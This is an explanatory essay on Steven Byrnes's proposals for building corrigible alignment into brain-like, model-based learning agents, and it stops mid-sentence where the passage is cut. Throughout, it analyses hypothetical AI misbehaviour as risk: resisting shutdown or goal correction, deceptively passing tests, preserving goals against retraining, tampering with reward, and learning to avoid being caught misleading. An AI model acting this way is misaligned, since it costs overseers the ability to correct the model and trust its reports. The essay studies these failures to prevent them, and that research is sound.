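# Steven Byrnes on building corrigible alignment into a model-based learning agent

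## The 2019 post and the goal it proposes

Corrigible alignment is a proposal in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the ends their makers intend. Programmers would give an AI the goal of helping certain people achieve whatever they are trying to achieve, rather than a description of a good world to bring about. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. The proposal's name comes from *corrigibility*, an AI's disposition to help its supervisors correct, redirect or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. The two ideas overlap but are not the same, which has confused some readers.

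Steven Byrnes, "a physicist turned AGI safety researcher" (Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, 2022), posted *Thoughts on implementing corrigible robust alignment* on 26 November 2019. "Robust" means that the AI has the intended goal even in situations unlike its training. The post briefly surveys ways one might program such an AI. Byrnes ran no experiments for it and offered no finished design, and he ended by admitting that he did not know how to build one. His later work, which develops the sketch, is about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical future AI that uses learning algorithms like those of the human brain, rather than today's language models. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he calls the two profoundly different classes of algorithm and warns against extrapolating from one to the other.

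### The kind of agent Byrnes assumes

The agent is a model-based reinforcement learner that works roughly as follows. A learning algorithm finds patterns in the agent's observations, then patterns among those patterns, and gradually builds a world-model, the agent's learned picture of how things are and what would follow from its actions. The agent uses the world-model to imagine plans. Another learned component, the value function, scores each plan, and the agent acts on one that scores well. The programmers write a reward function that rates how good or bad the current situation is. Its output adjusts the value function, so that similar plans score higher or lower next time.

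Only some of this is in the 2019 text. Byrnes assumes an AI that has goals, knows it has them and searches for ways to reach them. He also describes a world-model that the learner assembles from smaller models, and he mentions the dopamine-based human reward system, but he does not yet divide the agent into parts. In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (2020), he split it into two layers: an inner algorithm that learns, plans and acts, and a base layer that monitors the inner algorithm and sends rewards to "steer" it. His *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) lists all the components (world-model, planner, value function, reward function). He added that all the learned parts start from random settings and keep learning after the AI is in use.

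He defends that last assumption by arguing that an agent which breaks problems into pieces has to keep revising its values. Suppose the value function gives "inventing a better microscope" a high score, and the planner notices that a smaller laser would make the microscope possible. "Inventing a smaller laser" now needs a high score too, which nobody could have assigned in advance.

The reward function reads whatever inputs the programmers connect to it, which might be just the state of a button, while the value function reads the concepts in the world-model. A person can like football only after forming the concept of football, and can also like the idea that the universe is infinite, which no innate drive measures. The agent's goals are therefore in the value function, which the programmers cannot write directly, but they can write the reward function, which Byrnes compares to innate drives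 such as the aversion to pain.

### Goals about the world and goals about people

Byrnes first separates AIs that have an explicit goal from those that have none. The reinforcement learning systems of 2019 mostly belonged to the second group, since they had habits and inclinations that might look like goal-seeking but no goal represented inside them. He also includes in this group "tool AI", which does a bounded job for a user, and "microscope AI", a trained model that people study for the knowledge it contains but never allow to act. With some hesitation, he adds iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme for training an AI to imitate a person who has many AI assistants. He supports work on all of these but leaves them aside because he expects the AIs with explicit goals to be the most powerful.

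Some explicit goals refer directly to the world. A programmer who was very sure of a certain moral theory might want an AI to fill the universe with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Other goals refer to people, and Byrnes thought alignment researchers were mostly interested in these. Two well-known examples he gives are coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences without initially knowing what they are. A goal can also combine the two kinds, as in "cure Alzheimer's while respecting human norms," where the norms limit how the AI may pursue the cure.

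Byrnes calls a goal that refers to people a pointer, in the programmer's sense of a variable that holds the address of some data rather than the data itself. If the data change, the pointer leads to the new version. An AI with the fixed goal of finishing a bridge keeps building even after the town no longer wants it, whereas an AI whose goal points to what the town wants stops building.

Byrnes favours the pointer because it changes which intermediate steps are useful to the agent. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains that an agent with a fixed goal of maximising some quantity U will usually expect less U if people switch it off or rewrite its goal. It therefore has a reason to stop them, even when it knows they meant to give it a different goal. If the agent has a pointer instead, a supervisor who reaches for the off-switch is giving it information about what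 it is trying to serve.

As an invented example, suppose an agent thinks its plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its supervisor and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. She can tell which is true, and will press the switch only if the plan is bad. If the agent disables the switch, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it leaves the switch alone, she will stop a bad plan, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The agent has the same reason to ask her first.

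This holds only as long as shutdown instructions carry information about which actions are valuable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a value-learning agent then has an incentive to follow them, but that a programmer's mistake in setting up the agent's model can remove the incentive. In the calculation above, an error that made the agent certain of its plan would leave it expecting 10 with or without the switch, so any small loss from waiting would be reason enough to ignore her. Soares and colleagues describe a worse case. Programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, leave it unsure what satisfies them, and trust that they can always complain. The agent starts learning whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists anyone who tries to turn it off. It is uncertain about the details of its goal but not about the definition,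 which is where the programmers made their mistake. Byrnes says only that the nice subgoals "seem" to replace the dangerous ones, and the argument supports that for an agent whose pointer leads to the right place.

### A function or a hypothetical question

To act on such a goal, the agent must understand the moods, beliefs, goals and habits of the person it serves, among other things, well enough to base a goal on that understanding. Byrnes sees two ways to build the goal.

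One option is to define the goal as a function, f, of the states in the agent's model of the person. The simplest f is "the human achieves their goals". Byrnes sees problems with this, because people have conflicting goals, sadistic goals, and goals that come from false beliefs or a bad mood. A somewhat richer f would balance how much the person likes something, wants it, and approves of it. Much more elaborate versions exist.

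The other way is to have the agent work out what the person would do or say in a hypothetical situation. A simple example is whether she would approve if the agent told her what it was doing. Coherent extrapolated volition is a complicated example, in which the agent would work out what people would want after a great deal of improvement. In a post also titled *Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) takes as his concrete case an "approval-directed" agent, which works from human answers to the question "how happy would you be if I did *a*?"

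Suppose Ana, at the end of a fourteen-hour day, tells her AI assistant to delete the grant application they have worked on for three months. The assistant knows her well enough to predict that she will care about it again tomorrow.

If f is just "Ana achieves her goals", the assistant has to choose between her goal tonight of deleting the files and her standing goal of getting the grant. f can make finer distinctions by scoring wanting, liking and approving separately. Deletion might score +3 for wanting, +1 for liking, because the relief would be pleasant, and −3 for approving, because she thinks poorly of giving up at the last minute. Leaving the files alone scores 0. With equal weights, deletion totals +1, and the assistant deletes three months of work. If approval counts double, the total is −2 and the assistant keeps the files. The assistant could have a perfect model of Ana's states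 and still not know which weights to use.

The hypothetical question is whether Ana would approve if the assistant told her it was deleting the files. She would approve tonight but be appalled after eight hours' sleep, so the designer still has to decide which Ana's answer counts and how much she knows. Christiano's agent considers short-term preferences, so it would probably use the tired Ana's answer. Coherent extrapolated volition would consult someone wiser than either the tired or the rested Ana. A sensible assistant might look for an action that both would accept, such as moving the files to a folder that empties itself at noon, but it will not always find one.

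Byrnes treats the choice of f, or of the hypothetical scenario, as an open question in philosophy, and writing the code for it as an open question in computer science. In the example, an assistant that serves the rested Ana has a reason to disobey the direct order that the tired Ana has just given it. Whether that assistant is corrigible depends on whose definition one uses.

### Three meanings of "corrigible"

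Soares and colleagues, who introduced the notion of corrigibility, describe a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists outside correction. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent repairs it or at least tells someone. When the agent modifies itself or builds other agents, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

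Soares and colleagues studied a simplified case with a single shutdown button. The agent follows one utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) for ordinary work and switches to another, which rewards shutting down, when someone presses the button. The score for shutting down after a press is *c*. If *c* is low compared with what the agent can get by carrying on, the agent will sacrifice some utility to keep the button from being pressed. It will take an action that raises the chance of no press by δ if δ times the gap between the value of carrying on and *c* exceeds the utility the action is expected to lose. If *c* is too high, the agent may deliberately cause harm so that somebody presses the button. Setting *c* equal to the most the agent could get by carrying on removes both incentives in this simplified case, because it makes the agent indifferent to the button. But Soares and colleagues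 found no proposal that demonstrably met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

The shutdown sense of corrigibility does not require the agent to care what people want. An agent with Byrnes's pointer has a strong reason to find out why people are about to press the shutdown button, while an agent that is indifferent to the button has none.

Christiano uses "corrigible" in what he calls the broadest possible sense. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and fix his mistakes, keep him informed, help him clarify his preferences, and leave him in effective control of his resources. When the overseer presses the off button, such an agent turns off because the overseer prefers it to. Christiano contrasts this with turning off because of new evidence or delicately balanced incentives. He also warns that if an agent accepts correction only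 as a means to long-term values it shares with the overseer, a slight divergence in those values makes them adversaries, which he thinks can also happen in CIRL. This warning applies to Byrnes's argument for the pointer.

Byrnes took his own usage of "corrigible alignment" from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). In that paper, Evan Hubinger and his co-authors consider a training process that selects a model for doing well on some "base objective", and ask what happens if the trained model itself plans towards a goal. With enough training, the model has to learn the base objective in one of three ways. Training might write the objective directly into the model's goal. The model might instead know the objective and act as if it shared that goal for its own reasons, which is deception. Or the model might know the objective and its goal might come to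 "point to" that knowledge, which they call corrigible alignment. Such a model doesn't need to carry a complete copy of the objective, since it can look up parts of it in its surroundings. They specify that it is corrigible with respect to the base objective, "though not necessarily the programmer's intentions".

A few months later, Hubinger (2019) widened the term in *More variations on pseudo-alignment* to cover any model whose goal includes some kind of pointer to the base objective. He called the result corrigible robust alignment if the pointer keeps working in new situations, and corrigible pseudo-alignment if it leads to a fragile proxy. Byrnes's title comes from this pair of terms, but he made one large change by having the pointer lead to people and their goals instead of the objective used in training.

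Some alignment researchers object that the pointer sense misuses the word. Corrigibility, they say, was meant as insurance: the AI would do a limited task and let people repair it even if its goal had come out wrong. An AI that values whatever it infers people value gives no such insurance, because if the pointer is wrong, the AI has the usual reasons to prevent repairs. Even if the pointer is right, a very knowledgeable AI might conclude that the people trying to stop it have no reason to worry, and continue. A defender of CIRL replied that much correctable behaviour follows from people knowing things the AI does not. A parent is far more capable than a small child, but still stops doing something painful when the child cries. The rejoinder was that the parent has learned a fact and has not let the child change the parent's aims, which seems right. The objection therefore succeeds as a point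 about vocabulary, and Ana's assistant illustrates it, since the assistant can have exactly the goal Byrnes describes and still refuse an order. This does not settle whether the goal is a good one to build.

In his 2020 post on steered optimizers, Byrnes found a different fault in the borrowed definition. He considered what it would mean for a human, whose neocortex learns and plans while older parts of the brain send it rewards. A person whose goal pointed to the base objective would want whatever those older parts reward, and Byrnes suggested that the closest thing to this is hedonism. An AGI built this way would value the reward signal for its own sake. Its goal would match its reward function, but it would also have a motive to tamper with the signal, as a person might by wiring a button to the pleasure centres of the brain. He preferred to steer the system towards "the intentions of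 the programmer", which would address in one step both the gap between goal and reward and the gap between reward and what the programmer meant.

Thomas Kwa, commenting on the post, doubted the analogy. Kwa wrote that a goal that points outside the agent could point to any of several things upstream of it, not necessarily the nearest one. Byrnes answered that discussing the steered agent directly was probably more productive than arguing over the best analogy. Kwa's point allows for the goal Byrnes wanted, but someone still has to make the goal point to the programmer rather than the reward signal. The programmers can compute a reward from the first day, but the agent has to form the concept of "the intentions of the programmer" for itself, and until it does, its world-model contains nothing for the goal to point to.

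## Connecting the goal to the agent's learned model of people

Even after the agent has formed the concept, its programmers can't easily find it. A learning algorithm stores what it learns in a format that nobody chose, so the concept of a person may consist of thousands of unlabelled numbers that differ in every training run. The symbol grounding problem is how to connect fixed code, or an innate drive, to a concept like that.

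Byrnes first worked on this problem in people. In another 2019 post, on human instincts, he imagines that Alice gets two cookies and he gets only one. His neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, represents this as a pattern of firing neurons, but it has no concept of unfairness at birth. Indignation comes from older structures deeper in the brain, which have no representation of cookies. (He named the amygdala at the time, and later corrected this to the hypothalamus and brainstem.) Genes can't specify a nerve from the firing pattern to the indignation, because the pattern is different in every brain.

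The puzzle is this hard only if the neocortex starts out nearly blank and runs roughly the same learning algorithm throughout. Byrnes thought this was probably true but unproven, and he pointed readers to Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* for the evidence against it. If Pinker is right and genes build some knowledge of other minds into the neocortex, then the problem is easier for the brain than for the programmer, who can learn less from how the brain solves it.

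### How a brain might find other people

Some innate likings, such as the liking for sweetness, don't depend on learned concepts. Nerves from the taste buds branch, and one branch goes directly to older brain structures that produce pleasure. Chocolate is a learned concept, but a liking for it develops because eating it sets off the sweetness signal, and the neocortex learns to predict that signal. To provide a similar teaching signal for people, the older structures would need some way to detect a person before the neocortex has learned what a person is.

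Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, proposed such a mechanism for faces. In their theory, babies are born with some information about the structure of faces (CONSPEC), which draws their gaze to facelike patterns, and a separate process (CONLERN) learns what faces look like. As Byrnes describes it, a structure in the midbrain receives a blurry image and responds to three blobs placed like two eyes and a mouth. The neocortex then learns from whatever the baby is looking at. The detector can be crude because it only has to ensure that most of the training examples are faces.

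The best-known evidence comes from *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (Goren, Sarty and Wu, 1975). They moved patterns in front of forty newborns whose median age was nine minutes and who had not yet seen a real face. The babies turned their eyes and heads to follow a proper face pattern significantly more than either of two scrambled faces or a blank. The result remained controversial until *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues, 1991) replicated it. That paper also found that the tracking declines in the second month, around when Morton and Johnson think the learned system begins to guide where babies look.

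Newborns' preference for faces is better established than any explanation of it. *Face Processing in Early Development* (2022) describes a rival "top-heavy" hypothesis, that newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half because the retina is more sensitive there. Experience of faces can't be the whole cause, since *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) reports the same preference in newly hatched chicks and in tortoises that had never seen a face. *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?* (2026) still lists innate templates, top-heaviness, attention to eyes and rapid learning as competing accounts. Which account is right may not matter much for Byrnes's purpose, because a bias towards top-heavy patterns would also direct learning towards faces, provided that most of the top-heavy things a newborn sees up close are faces.

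Timing can also make up for a crude detector. Shortly after hatching, a chick becomes attached to the most conspicuous moving object around, which is its mother in nature but may be a box in a laboratory.

None of this explains the child's indignation over the cookies, because a face detector doesn't detect feelings. Byrnes also understood that people who are both deaf and blind have the usual social emotions. His alternative, which he called "wild speculation", is that a child's neocortex learns to predict the child's own emotions and later reuses the same model to predict Alice's. The older structures then receive predictions that something good is coming to the child and something better to Alice, which is enough to trigger indignation without any innate representation of a cookie.

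### Teaching the goal by example

In the November post, Byrnes considered four ways a programmer might make the connection. The most obvious to a machine-learning engineer in 2019 was end-to-end training. The programmers collect examples of people's behaviour, work out what f should be for each (or how the person would answer the hypothetical question), and give the agent the result as a reward or a label. The agent learns everything in between, so its goal, if it has one, lies somewhere in what it has learned, and the programmers never work on it directly. Byrnes expected systems like those of 2019 to behave as if they had the right goal, and perhaps to fail in unfamiliar situations. A future system might have an explicit goal, but it could be the wrong one.

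Different goals can fit the same examples. If programmers reward the assistant whenever Ana approves, then "do work Ana would approve of" and "get Ana to express approval" earn the same reward until the assistant finds a way to win praise for bad work. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes expects the agent to learn the worse goal first. A learner that predicts how people will react needs to know how it comes across, so "coming across as honest" is easier for it to learn than honesty. Every instance of approval also involves somebody expressing it, even when the work isn't honest.

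"End-to-middle" training stops the learning partway. The programmers supply labels for people's inner states, such as "grumpiness level 2, boredom level 6, hunger level 3", and the system learns to estimate these quantities from what it sees and hears. The programmers then write the goal as a formula over the estimates, so the goal is in code they can read and only its inputs are learned. Byrnes thought this might be somewhat safer, but he couldn't say what the labels should be or how to combine them. It is also unclear who could supply them, since nobody can see another person's boredom. If the labellers judge by faces, the system will learn to detect bored-looking faces and will miss the boredom that a polite listener hides.

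In Byrnes's later account of the brain, small predictors similarly learn to turn the neocortex's concepts into signals with a fixed meaning, such as pain or arousal. The learner's own body supplies the labels, but that alone doesn't explain how a signal about one's own pain could carry information about someone else's.

### A built-in model of a person

Byrnes's third route was the closest to biology. He supposed that the brain understands new things by fitting them to templates it already has, as when something at the edge of one's vision seems to move like a squirrel. Programmers could load one template in advance, a model of a human being with moods and beliefs. The agent would learn to match this template to the people it met. The programmers would attach the goal to the template's parts, which they could locate because they had put them there. Byrnes was "very hazy" on how to code any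 of this.

Hubinger replied that a researcher at Google was working on a similar idea, building a model of the reward function into the network itself so that the agent could access the structure of the reward directly instead of guessing it from past rewards. Hubinger objected first that programmers would need an explicit model of the reward, in a form that lets a computer calculate how a small change in behaviour changes the reward. His second objection was that the agent would still have to learn how to act and how much future reward to expect, and it could acquire a wrong goal in learning either. The first objection is especially hard to meet here, because an explicit model of the reward would have to include f.

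The agent can also match the template to things that aren't people, such as a teddy bear or Mother Earth, and so trade off people's welfare against a toy's. Byrnes calls this error anthropomorphising. The opposite error is dehumanisation, in which the agent models some people without using the template and so ignores their welfare. Humans make both errors, which he took as a bad sign but not a decisive one.

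High accuracy does not remove the problem. In an invented example, a hospital robot correctly classifies 99 per cent of people and 99 per cent of everything else. In a week it meets 1,000 people and 99,000 other objects, among them coats on hooks, posters and training dummies. It recognises 990 people and misses 10. It also mistakes 990 objects for people, so half of the 1,980 "people" it cares about are not people. A stricter threshold might cut the false matches to 99 but raise the number of missed people to 50. A second look helps if the errors are random, but not if the robot always fails to recognise a patient under a blanket.

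### From the template to social drives

By 2022, when he began his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes had dropped the idea of a ready-made model of a person but kept the hook into the learned model. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an instalment of that series, calls the brain's older, innately wired structures the "Steering Subsystem". Suppose a predictor has learned to make a person cringe at the thought "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with that one, so the predictor responds weakly to it too. Byrnes calls this weak response a transient empathetic simulation. It gives the Steering Subsystem a signal about someone else's feelings in a form that innate circuitry can use.

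The difficulty is telling the echo apart from one's own feelings. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a sequence of steps:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices, gait and so on switch on a flag that means, roughly, "thinking of another person". Predictors learn to switch it on when the person is absent but in mind.
2. The flag briefly cuts off attention to one's own bodily sensations, while other reflexes draw attention to the person, here called Zoe. Any concept of a feeling that is active at that moment is therefore probably about Zoe.
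3. A predictor that has learned only from one's own feelings reads the concept and signals, say, displeasure. It doesn't update itself, because learning is switched off while attention is elsewhere.
4. Since the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the signal as Zoe's displeasure and issues a reward or a punishment.

Two further quantities set the size and direction of the reward. One is where the person falls between friend and enemy, and the other is the agent's jolt of arousal on noticing the person, which tracks how much is at stake. Roughly, the reward is *s* × *a* × *p*, where *s* is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, *a* is arousal and *p* is how pleased the other person seems. If a friendly neighbour is upset (*p* = −2, *a* = 1), the reward is −2. If a friendly boss is equally upset and *a* is 3, the reward is −6, whereas an enemy's distress produces a positive reward.

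In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses "Sympathy Reward" for both the reward of believing that a friend feels good and the punishment of believing that a friend feels bad. "Approval Reward" is the special case in which the friend's feelings are about you. He once thought that the wish to be liked needed its own innate drive. He now thinks the circuit behind Sympathy Reward also produces this wish, because the events that trigger the circuit most strongly include eye contact, someone turning to face you and someone saying "hey". At those moments the other person is usually thinking about you, so you learn to want them to feel good about you. If this is right, a designer could shift the balance between the two rewards by changing which encounters trigger the circuit.

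Both rewards can come from thought alone, because the predictors feed into the reward function. Byrnes gives the example of a spider. Believing that one is nearby feels bad even with your eyes closed. Similarly, people can get a little Approval Reward by imagining how they look to someone they admire. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day, and traces pride, self-image and much norm-following to the habit. For example, someone whose friends admire baggy jeans feels a little proud of wearing them even when alone.

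A reader objected that this could sustain the punishment of norm-breakers but not start it, because punishing someone wins approval only where people already understand what punishment signals. Byrnes conceded that something else has to come first and suggested ordinary conflicts of interest, such as two sisters who want different dinners and get angry with each other. Once everyone has learned that anger at a behaviour means disliking it, people can use anger to advertise their values.

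The theory remains largely untested. Byrnes has high confidence in the innate detectors and the predictors, less in the empathetic simulation, and least in the particular circuit for compassion and spite. Nobody has identified the neurons for the friend–enemy quantity. He cites experiments in which rats free only the trapped companions they are friendly with, but notes that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

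The 2026 notes revisit the two recognition errors as the problem of getting the right "moral circle", but the error rates are no longer fixed as they were for the hospital robot. *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail to reach a suffering person: not thinking about them, not seeing them as a person, seeing them as an enemy, seeing them as unimportant, or believing they are fine. Each one also relieves the observer's own discomfort, so a learner with Sympathy Reward has a reason to help and a reason to look away. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is part of what keeps people from always looking away, because imagining oneself as compassionate is pleasant. An AGI with Sympathy Reward would have the same incentive to wrongly leave people out of its moral circle.

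Even if an AGI recognised everyone correctly, Byrnes expects that Sympathy Reward alone would lead it to maximise pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. He hopes Approval Reward would oppose this by making the AGI want to respect people's preferences, but he finds the combined effect of the two rewards very hard to predict.

### Searching the world-model

In the remaining route from 2019, the agent first learns its world-model, and then the programmers look through it, without a template, for whatever resembles a model of a human and attach the goal there. Byrnes thought the world-model would be too complicated to search by hand and suggested a semi-automatic version, in which a template-matcher flags matches and near-matches for a programmer to check.

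In 2023 he turned the idea into a plan, which he called mediocre. In his starting example, the person you most admire tells you that the moon is wonderful. You might then come to value the moon and find any plan involving it more attractive. Programmers could do the same to an AGI by editing its value function. Its world-model would be too big to search for the right concept, so they would use language to find it. They would let the AGI watch videos, record which of its artificial neurons are active when someone says "human flourishing", and give that pattern a very high value.

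The pattern might turn out to mean "person saying the words 'human flourishing'", so the programmers would have to study when else it is active and what it connects to. They would also have to make the edit after the AGI has learned the concept but before it can resist. Byrnes considered using "I am being corrigible and helpful" as the concept, but a video can't provide an example of it because the concept is about the AGI itself. The programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and its behaviour would look the same if it were pretending. This is a serious limitation for a plan that grew out of a post about corrigible alignment.

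*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes the 2023 plan as one of two that are unusually specific and practical, though untested. *My AGI safety research* (2025) still lists the plan's general approach, editing an AGI's desires, as one of Byrnes's two, but by July 2026 he had become much more pessimistic about it than about designing a reward function inspired by human social instincts.

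The 2026 notes still include inspection, but in a smaller role. An AGI's reward function needs access to concepts of human emotions before the AGI can have anything like Sympathy Reward, and Byrnes compares three ways to provide that access. Programmers could give the AGI humanlike emotions and let it learn labels from them, as the brain does. They could let it learn about emotions by watching people, then find and label the concepts it has learned. Or they could hand-craft that part of the world-model, which is what the human template amounted to in 2019.

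He suspects that hand-crafting is "kinda incoherent". It is easy to list emotions but hard to specify how each one relates to faces, voices, situations and everything else in the world, which the agent has to learn. The objection seems right, and it also explains why he could never say how to code the template. All three methods would benefit from a detailed account of how human emotions work, but none exists.

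Byrnes sees no alternative to copying biology for the other steps. Ordinary machine-learning classifiers could detect faces and speech, and he would tune them to people and not to animals. Animals would then depend on people wanting to treat them well. Videos could train Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward requires live people who react to the AGI, and the programmers could choose whose approval counts. For the emotion concepts themselves, he leans towards inspecting the model, but he has not settled whether the AGI's reactions should keep updating as it learns.

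## Keeping the goal as the agent learns and gains power

In 2019 Byrnes hoped that the agent might help preserve a good goal. An agent judges every plan by its current goals, including a plan that would change those goals. If several goals fit its training, it may therefore settle on the first one it finds and then resist the others. He called this value lock-in.

He gave an example that he admitted was oversimplified. Having a family activates the brain's reward system, and so would wireheading, which means pressing a button that stimulates that system directly. People with families would be horrified at the thought of neglecting them for the button, while people addicted to the button would be just as horrified at the thought of giving it up for a family.

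Suppose, using invented numbers, that Tom's innate reward system would produce 5 units for an evening with his children and 50 for an evening with the button. His value function has learned from experience to score an evening at home at 5. It scores pressing the button at 0 because he has never pressed it, even though he has read that it feels marvellous. He also expects that he would neglect his children if he pressed it, and that thought scores −20. The button plan totals −20, so Tom declines it, although he has no false beliefs about the button and it would give him ten times the reward of an evening at home. Byrnes has described his own attitude to cocaine in a similar way. He knows it would produce intense feelings, but imagining taking it leaves him mostly unmoved, because reading about a feeling barely changes what one wants.

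Suppose someone makes Tom press the button, and each press moves the button's score a tenth of the way towards 50. After six presses the button scores about 23. Tom subtracts 20 for his children, which leaves the plan at 3, so he still prefers to stay at home. After the seventh press the plan scores 6, which beats the evening at home, and from then on Tom will resist anyone who tries to take the button away.

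Programmers could try to use this effect by controlling what the agent learns first, though Byrnes wasn't sure he would bet his life on this working. If they train the agent with rewards, they want the intended goal to be its first interpretation of those rewards. If they give it a built-in model of a person, they want it to match that model to real people before it encounters things that only resemble people, such as teddy bears.

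The programmers would still have to find out which goal the agent had acquired. Byrnes suggested testing it with adversarial examples, which are situations designed to make a nearly right goal produce visibly wrong behaviour. For example, they could give an assistant a task in which shoddy work looks better than good work, to learn whether it wants to do good work or to win praise. He didn't know how to come up with many such cases systematically, or how anyone would know when to stop. The agent would also need realistic sights and sounds to react to. He saw no way to produce them unless the agent trained in a virtual universe, which he thought was probably a good idea anyway.

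Deceptive agents are harder to catch, because an agent that knows what its testers want can do it. Byrnes later pointed out that a corrigible agent and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons, so a test would have to look inside the agent to tell them apart. Lock-in makes this worse. Once an agent has settled on the wrong goal, it has a reason to pass the tests, since the programmers would change its goal if it failed. Adversarial examples are therefore most useful early, before the agent understands that it is in training.

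### Whether first goals last

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes mostly believes that people keep learning whatever habits and preferences best suit their innate drives in their present surroundings, rather than learning them in childhood and keeping them for life. His reasons are that the effects of parenting style fade as children grow up and that whole societies change their minds, as Americans did about gay marriage. Over a long life people move, change jobs and fall in love, so they try out many ways of living, including some that their upbringing hid from them. He allows for exceptions such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

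By this account Tom would probably press the button sooner or later. But an AGI might protect its goals better than a person can. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which an agent avoids experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes himself has never smoked, for example, because he doesn't want to become addicted. An AGI could also edit its own code to stop its desires from updating, while Tom has no practical way to do the same through brain surgery.

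Byrnes expects AGIs to want to preserve their goals by default, especially if they care about the distant future. Someone running a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer. An AGI with bad goals would have the same reason to resist programmers trying to correct them.

The default may not hold for an AGI with humanlike social drives. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that most agents would form wishes about their own desires only as a means to an end. For example, an agent that wants to cure cancer wants to keep that desire until it has found the cure. People's wishes about their own desires come mostly from Approval Reward, the reward for being well thought of, so they want to have whatever desires would impress the people they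 admire. They welcome changes in their desires if the people they admire think well of someone who changes with age. An AGI built on Byrnes's preferred plan would therefore lack much of the resistance he was counting on in 2019, which could make it easier both to correct and to corrupt.

An agent can also lose a goal it is trying to keep. Byrnes described an AI that does whatever its supervisor wants. By studying her, it learns how much she loves her best friend, and it gradually comes to care about the friend too. It then resolves to help the supervisor with everything unless she someday tries to hurt her friend. The AI is no longer corrigible, although it never set out to change its goal and none of its beliefs were false. His debate opponent replied that more intelligent agents should be better at keeping their goals stable. Byrnes answered that what matters is whether an agent learns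 to do so before it is capable enough for a changed goal to be dangerous. His opponent's reply doesn't address this, because greater intelligence brings both abilities and could bring either one first.

### The updating dilemma

If the programmers can't rely on the agent to keep a good goal, they have to decide how long to keep training its desires. An AGI has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but *Perils* points out that programmers could pause the separate process by which rewards update its desires.

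If the programmers never pause the reward function's updates to the AGI's desires, those desires will match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. For example, if the reward function includes human feedback, an AGI might learn to kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback. If the programmers do pause the updates, the AGI's concepts will keep changing while its reactions to them stay the same, and eventually what it was taught will no longer mean what it used to.

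Suppose programmers rate an AGI's written reports as honest or dishonest, and they miss one lie in twenty because it leaves out something they can't check. If the ratings keep updating the AGI, it learns that such omissions get good ratings. As its research gets further ahead of theirs, they can check less of what it writes, and it leaves out more. Suppose instead that they stop the updates after a year, when the AGI has learned to dislike writing false sentences. Later it explains its findings through interactive simulations that contain no sentences, and it has to decide whether choosing what the viewer sees first is dishonest, which its training didn't cover.

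A person would think about the new case from several angles and notice how each one felt. Byrnes argues that because people rely on their moral feelings in this way, ideas like "human flourishing" seem easier to extend to strange situations than they are. An AGI whose programmers have only marked the concept as desirable has no such feelings to rely on. It might form a preference almost at random, or replace the old concept with new ones that it doesn't care about.

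Pausing only some of the updates might help, and human compassion seems to work partly this way. In a thought experiment, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers him worse and worse bargains, until he can get his spouse a small bubble tea by destroying a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. The brain learns to recognise other minds when people are physically present, and it doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. In 2025 he attributed much of such decency to this pause in updates. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* corrects this, saying that pausing updates by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion, whereas kindness to the aliens comes from a reward function that responds to the belief that they are happy.

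By July 2026 Byrnes had spent a long time going in circles, rejecting one plan because of one side of the dilemma and then its replacement because of the other. He now tentatively prefers to let the AGI keep updating, as people do, and to trust it to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. An AGI that mainly advises people would also postpone some, but not all, of the strange cases, since hard thinking about philosophy can change one's concepts without new technology. His answer still involves a weaker form of lock-in, because the AGI will protect good values only if it already has them.

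### Which motives come first

Byrnes doubts that an AGI would learn the good values first. As the previous section explained, an agent that learns from people's approval will find it easier to seem honest than to be honest. *Perils* applies the same argument to punishment. Byrnes is "pretty sure" that an agent would learn the loophole, "don't get caught being misleading", before the rule "don't be misleading", because getting caught immediately annoys the other person. He sees no reason to think the honest rule is simpler, since an agent needs to model the other person's beliefs to follow either one. If he is right, programmers who stopped training early, hoping to do so before the agent learned the loophole, would preserve the wrong motive.

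Byrnes has looked for an alternative in how people come to take pride in a virtue or an interest. In his example of what he calls the person-first pathway, Approval Reward makes Bob a proud wine connoisseur because his friends or favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs.

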